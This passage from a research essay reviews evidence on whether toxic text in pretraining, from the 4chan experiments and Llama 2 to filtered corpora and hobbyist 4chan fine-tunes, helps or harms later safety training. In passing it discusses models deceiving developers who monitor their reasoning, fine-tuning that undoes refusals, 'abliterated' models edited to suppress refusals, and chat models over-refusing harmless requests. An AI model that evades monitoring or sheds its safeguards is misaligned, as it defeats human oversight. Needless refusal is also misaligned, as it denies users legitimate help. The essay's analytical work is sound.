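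They argue that this doesn't contradict the findings about toxicity, and they're right about the mechanism. Nearly every word in an insult also appears in harmless text, so a model can't recognize insults by their unfamiliar words. But the experiment does contradict a broader conclusion people sometimes draw from the 4chan result, that a model must always learn harmful material before it can be taught to refuse.

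The shortcut has a drawback. When the researchers trained linear probes to tell neurology from infectious disease, the probes did worse on the filtered models than on the ordinary one. Refusing a whole subject may be acceptable for nerve agents, but not for medicine, where a model should answer a question about safe doses and decline one about poisoning. A filtered model could learn to refuse all medical questions, but it would struggle to make that distinction.

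### Keeping a habit of refusal

Lu and colleagues found that safety text at the end of pretraining protects refusals during DPO. That text contained harmful scenarios, so the finding seems at first to support exposure. The researchers assembled the text from existing datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts and collections of attacks on chatbots, and repeated its 219 million distinct tokens a little over twice.

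The protection also appeared with reinforcement learning, not only with DPO. Lu and colleagues trained two of the models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding correct answers. Both learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the model whose pretraining ended with web text and by 6.1 points in the one whose pretraining ended with safety text. Neither model had simply copied phrases such as "I cannot help with that" from its pretraining text, since prose about values contained more of these phrases than the safety text did, yet the model trained on that prose did worse.

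Synthetic textbooks also gave some protection, even though they contained no collection of harmful requests, so the result is weaker evidence that exposure to harmful text is what helps. After DPO, the textbook model's overall refusal rate wasn't significantly different from the safety-text model's, though its advantage over the web-text model was uneven across the tests.

The safety text also preserved refusals of harmless requests. During DPO, it prevented the loss of 11.3 points of refusal on toxic requests from a test called OR-Bench, and 13.5 points on requests from the same test that only sound harmful. If the text had taught the model to recognize harm, we would expect a larger gain on the toxic requests. The result looks more like a stronger general tendency to refuse. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' output was.

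The results were better when the researchers repeated the experiment on a second model, Pythia-1B. After DPO, the model trained on the safety text refused 69.1% of harmful requests, compared with 59.0% for the one trained on web text, and both refused harmless-sounding requests equally often. Exposure to criticized harmful text may therefore improve judgement in some models, but the evidence is one small-scale comparison.

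The order of the text had a similar effect in both this study and the Geodesic one. Safety text helped, and misalignment stories did lasting harm, only when they came last. Models seem to become more like the text they see last. If this also holds for toxic text, a developer who adds toxic forum posts near the end of pretraining could lose the benefit and end up with a model that produces abuse.

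### Dispositions and capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the 4chan result with their own success at filtering. They suspect that exposure to unwanted text helps only with what they call propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request. They argue that precise knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, so a model that isn't trained on that part won't have it.

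Rudeness is a tendency, and any fluent model has the words to insult someone, so it has to recognize an insult to avoid writing one. But explaining how to grow a virus is a capability, and a model that never learned the steps can't be tricked into revealing them.

The account of capabilities fits the evidence well. In both filtering studies, models were hard to retrain in the removed subject. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text to undo token removal as to undo a leading method for erasing knowledge after pretraining. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues showed. It can also work out a missing fact from permitted ones, as the Tsinghua group's models did with drug side effects.

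The evidence for the account of dispositions is weaker, though one finding supports it. O'Brien and colleagues attacked several versions of a filtered model from Maini and colleagues' study and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Filtering evidently doesn't protect a habit of refusing the way it protects ignorance. That is a reason not to rely on filtering, but more evidence is needed to support exposure.

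The other studies don't consistently show that including unwanted text helps when the trait being trained is a disposition. Choosing to deceive a developer is a disposition, but removing text about AI produced a better finished model than leaving it in. Even for toxicity, the original example, Coalson and colleagues' models, which had been trained not to predict toxic words, were far less toxic after DPO than ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford's models best learned to refuse health questions, also a disposition, when they had been trained on no medical text.

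That last case suggests a better dividing line. Exposure may matter when wanted and unwanted text use the same words, because a model then needs examples of both to learn the difference. An insult and a joke between friends can be nearly identical, whereas a protocol for culturing a virus looks like little else on the web. If so, exposure should help most with subtle abuse and least with specialized knowledge, whether or not the target is called a disposition. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could filter only coded insults from one corpus and only obvious slurs from another, then compare how well a model trained on each learns to avoid both.

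Some unwanted behaviour requires both inclination and knowledge. For example, to deceive the people who monitor it, a model has to be inclined to do so and has to know how the monitoring works. The Geodesic group favours adding positive stories to influence the inclination, but it also thinks developers may need to filter out detailed descriptions of how they monitor a model's reasoning. Rathi and Radford expect their method to work for such text, though they haven't tried it. Coded slurs are a harder case, because a model needs the same knowledge to recognise one as to use one, so filtering out that knowledge removes both abilities.

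## What released models show

Two years before the Harvard experiment, Meta made a similar argument for leaving toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data. Touvron et al. (2023) claimed that a lightly filtered model needs fewer examples to learn safe behaviour afterwards. The Llama 2 chat models produced almost no toxic text on Meta's test, but Meta didn't report results for a more heavily filtered version. Other released models usually lack this comparison too, because developers normally release a model with one set of pretraining data and one post-training recipe.

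### Meta's reasons for not filtering

Meta excluded some websites that held a lot of personal information from Llama 2's pretraining data, but did no other filtering. Touvron and colleagues give three reasons: an unfiltered model is more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about some groups of people, and safety training needs fewer examples when the model is unfiltered.

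Experiments by Longpre's and Welbl's groups give some support to the first two reasons. Touvron and colleagues cite papers by Welbl, Korbak and Xu for the third, but none of those papers measured how many safety examples a model needs. Korbak and colleagues found that models ended up more toxic when labels were added late in training, which is, if anything, a reason not to leave toxicity to post-training.

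Touvron and colleagues also say they observed the effect, but their safety chapter doesn't identify the models they compared. In a separate experiment, they trained six versions of Llama 2 with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples, alongside about 900,000 examples of helpful answers. Safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, and average helpfulness stayed about the same. But all six versions had the same pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether filtering changes how many safety examples a model needs. Repeating it with a model pretrained on filtered data would have tested the claim.

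The impression may come from a remark that the model quickly learned to write detailed safe answers. It learned so quickly that Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after a few thousand and switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a second model, trained on people's preferences, rates highly. A model trained on filtered data might have learned just as quickly.

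Controlled experiments have had mixed results. Adding 4chan text made DPO more effective in the Harvard experiment, but removing medical words helped Rathi and Radford's models learn to refuse health questions. Meta's claim may therefore hold for rude language but not for specialized knowledge.

It is also unclear how much toxic text Llama 2 learned from. Touvron and colleagues ran a hate-speech classifier on a tenth of the English text, scoring each document by the average of its lines. Only about 0.2% of documents scored 0.5 or higher, though a long article with a few hateful lines could score lower. Llama 2's corpus had 2 trillion tokens, so if those documents were of average length, they would contain roughly 4 billion tokens. That is about twice as much text as the 4chan posts in the Harvard group's 10% mixture, which is plenty if the absolute number of examples matters. But it is a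 far smaller share of the training data, so if relative frequency matters, Llama 2 was closer to the Harvard group's clean model.

### A reversal that post-training could explain

Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with other open models before and after post-training. The table shows the percentage of continuations of ToxiGen prompts that a classifier rated toxic. These percentages aren't comparable with the Perspective scores from the Harvard experiment.

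| Model, 7 billion parameters | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.25 | 0.00 |
| Falcon | 14.53 | 7.89 |
| MPT | 22.32 | 16.33 |

Falcon's developers filtered out whole websites by address, and their base model was less toxic than Llama 2's. After post-training, Llama 2 was the less toxic of the two. This looks like the Harvard reversal, but the MPT row suggests that differences in post-training could also explain it. MPT and Llama 2 were only about a point apart before post-training and 16 points apart after it.

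Meta's safety training went beyond the demonstrations and RLHF. Meta also had the model answer risky prompts with an added instruction to be safe, then trained it to give the same answers without that instruction. More than 350 people tried to provoke unsafe output, and Meta used what they found for further training. This training could explain the zero in the table whether or not the pretraining data was filtered.

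Base toxicity also varies within a family of models. It ranged from 21.19% to 26.10% across the four sizes of Llama 2, and the larger Falcon model, with 40 billion parameters, scored 23.44%. Comparing Llama 2 only with the larger Falcon would show no advantage for Falcon's filter.

Meta left toxic text in Llama 2's pretraining data, but the chat models still sometimes refused harmless requests that contained words such as "bomb". These refusals became more common as Meta added safety data, though they were rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%.

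Touvron and colleagues warn against deploying the base models without substantial safety training. Because Meta published the parameters, it can't enforce that advice or prevent people from undoing its own safety training. Developers of open models can't place a safety filter between the model and its users, so Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) argue instead in *Toxicity of the Commons* that developers should start by filtering the training data thoroughly.

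### What other developers remove

Many developers do filter, but they remove different things. The table summarizes the methods that Arnett and colleagues describe for several corpora and models.

| Corpus or model | Method |
|---|---|
| FineWeb, Llama 3 | Remove pages from listed web addresses |
| Dolma, used for OLMo | Remove text that classifiers label as hate or "not safe for work" |
| ROOTS, used for BLOOM | Remove texts with many words typical of pornographic spam |
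| Gopher | Filter with Google SafeSearch, which mainly targets pornography |
| PaLM 2 | Add labels based on Perspective scores to part of the data |

Several of these filters mainly target pornography. Arnett and colleagues point out that blocking web addresses removes little other offensive text, and that blocking pornography also removes some text by or about LGBTQ+ people and some text in African-American English. A "filtered" corpus may therefore still contain many insults. Comparing Llama 3 with Llama 2 wouldn't isolate the effect of hostile text, even if the two models were otherwise identical.

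PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, is the only entry in the table that used labels. It shows that a large developer considered labelling practical, but it doesn't test whether labels work better than removal.

Commercial developers often disclose much less. Soldaini and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Dolma* that Llama 2 apparently had no toxicity filter, but they knew "next to nothing" about the first Claude's training data. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that Anthropic used several cleaning and filtering methods for Claude 3, and that Qwen's developers combined scoring by models with human review. Neither description includes how much text was removed or what it contained, so outsiders can't relate the filtering to the finished model's behaviour.

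### Old books with content warnings

Common Corpus is a large collection of public-domain text, mostly from 18th- and 19th-century books and periodicals. Arnett and colleagues at PleIAs, a Paris company, took a middle course between removing its toxic text and leaving it untouched. They wanted to keep as much of the collection as possible because public-domain text is scarce and its historical context is part of its value.

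Toxicity classifiers made for web text worked badly on old text. The one tested gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and gave too much weight to words such as "army". Word lists were no better. In one collection of old newspapers, for example, "bitch" always meant a female animal.

They therefore built their own classifier, Celadon. They had Llama 3.1 rate 2 million passages and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of the ratings. It gives each text a score from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. The total decides what happens to the text:

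- Texts with a total of up to 3 stay as they are, unless a single category has a score of 3.
- Texts with a total of 4 to 6, or a 3 in a single category, get a content warning.
- Texts with a total of 7 or more go to a language model for rewriting.

The warning is in the same language as the text and explains why the text may be harmful. For the most toxic texts, the language model removes the toxicity while keeping the style and content as close to the original as it can. If a text contains nothing but hatred, the model turns it into an argument against that hatred.

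Under these rules, even a very hateful text can keep its original wording. A pamphlet that preaches racial hatred and calls for violence would score 3 for race and 3 for violence. If it scored 0 in the other categories, its total would be 6, and it would only get a warning. Rewriting requires a total of 7, which takes points in at least three categories. The policy therefore leaves a model with plenty of hostile text to learn from, accompanied by criticism, much like the labelled data in other experiments.

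Arnett and colleagues measured how well Celadon matched Llama 3.1's ratings, not how a language model behaved after training on the corpus. Their choice of thresholds shows what they wanted to preserve, but it is not evidence that adding warnings works better than removing toxic text or leaving it unchanged.

### GPT-4chan and the truthfulness test

Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and AI researcher, released the best-known 4chan model, GPT-4chan, in June 2022. According to its model card, he fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, for one pass through the archive that the Harvard group later used. He was trying to imitate the board. GPT-J had already finished pretraining, and Kilcher applied no detoxification after fine-tuning, so GPT-4chan can't test the Harvard claim.

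He then let bots running the model post on the board. They wrote more than 30,000 posts within a few days, according to The Gradient (2022), and people downloaded the model over 1,400 times before the hosting site Hugging Face disabled access.

GPT-4chan entered the debate about toxic data because it scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to trigger common misconceptions. In a video quoted by Fortune (2022), Kilcher said that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" makes a model more truthful. According to Fortune, he also acknowledged that the benchmark might be at fault.

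The figures support that doubt. On the multiple-choice version with one correct option, GPT-4chan scored 22.5%, about the same as the 22.6% expected from random guessing. Models of that period often did worse than chance because they had learned the misconceptions in the wrong options. As The Gradient argues, fine-tuning on a narrow set of posts probably made GPT-4chan forget some of these misconceptions and answer more randomly. Fine-tuning on meaningless strings might also have raised the score.

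GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. But TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it avoids stating anything false, so a refusal or an irrelevant remark can pass. Answering every question with "who cares" would get a perfect score for truthfulness but a low one for informativeness, which the test also measures. The Gradient also notes that the model that graded the answers was probably trained on little text like GPT-4chan's.

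In a less publicized part of the model card, Kilcher suggests detecting toxic text by comparing how probable it is under GPT-4chan and under GPT-J. Text that is much more probable under GPT-4chan resembles the board's posts and may be toxic. He describes the first results as promising but gives no figures. The method could also mistake harmless forum slang for abuse, since it measures only resemblance to 4chan.

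### Later models tuned on 4chan

A newer version of Kilcher's experiment had the opposite result on TruthfulQA. frzr-labs made *Yotsuba* by continuing to pretrain Qwen 2.5 7B on over 2 million threads from the same board. The model's score on a different multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA fell from 56.33 to 48.54. The developers suggest that conspiracy theories and satire in the threads made it worse at selecting facts.

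Forgetting could explain both results. It would raise the score of a model that starts below chance, by weakening its misconceptions, but lower the score of one that has learned to avoid them. Yotsuba also did worse on 9 of the other 10 tests of general ability, mathematics and science. Its score on one mathematics test fell from 36.30 to 27.78, which conspiracy theories would not easily explain. frzr-labs report small changes in both directions on two tests of social bias and one of moral judgement, but they report no tests of toxic output.

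Other hobbyists claim that 4chan data makes models more capable. The most prominent example in 2026 is *Assistant_Pepe_70B*, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B by a developer known as SicariusSicariiStuff. In an April update, the developer reports that it ranked first among models of its size on UGI, a community benchmark that gives models credit for answering questions that others refuse. On the benchmark's measure of general intelligence, it scored at least 35.25, compared with 30.87 for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B.

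The developer takes this as evidence that 4chan data is valuable. However, the comparison is between two complete post-training recipes, and no version was tuned on the same data without the 4chan posts. The developer also highlights two trick questions that the 70B model answered correctly. A 32B version, built on a Qwen model and tuned on the same data, never got both right, so the data alone can't explain the 70B model's correct answers.

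The developer rates the 70B model 9.5 out of 10, where 10 means completely uncensored. That is an advantage on UGI, but a company that wants its model to decline harmful requests would consider it a defect.

The smaller version is even harder to interpret. The news site AI-Radar reported that this version outperformed Nvidia's Nemotron base model, but gave no figures. According to Featherless' *Assistant_Pepe_8B* page, the developer started from an "abliterated" model, one already edited to suppress refusals. Any comparison with the unedited original would therefore mix the effect of that edit with the effect of the 4chan posts.

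All of these models were also trained on 4chan text after ordinary pretraining. In the Geodesic experiment, stories about misaligned AI did lasting harm when they were added late, but not when they were spread throughout pretraining. So even in a careful test, a community model might behave worse than a model that had the same posts mixed into its pretraining data from the start.

One release could still help separate the effects of toxicity from those of forum style. For the *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on 4chan posts, mostly from 2023, leaving out the Politically Incorrect board. The announcement includes no benchmark results, and the other boards also contain abuse. But a researcher could fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on an equal amount of text from the excluded board, measure the toxicity of both sets of posts, and apply the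 same DPO to both Llama versions.
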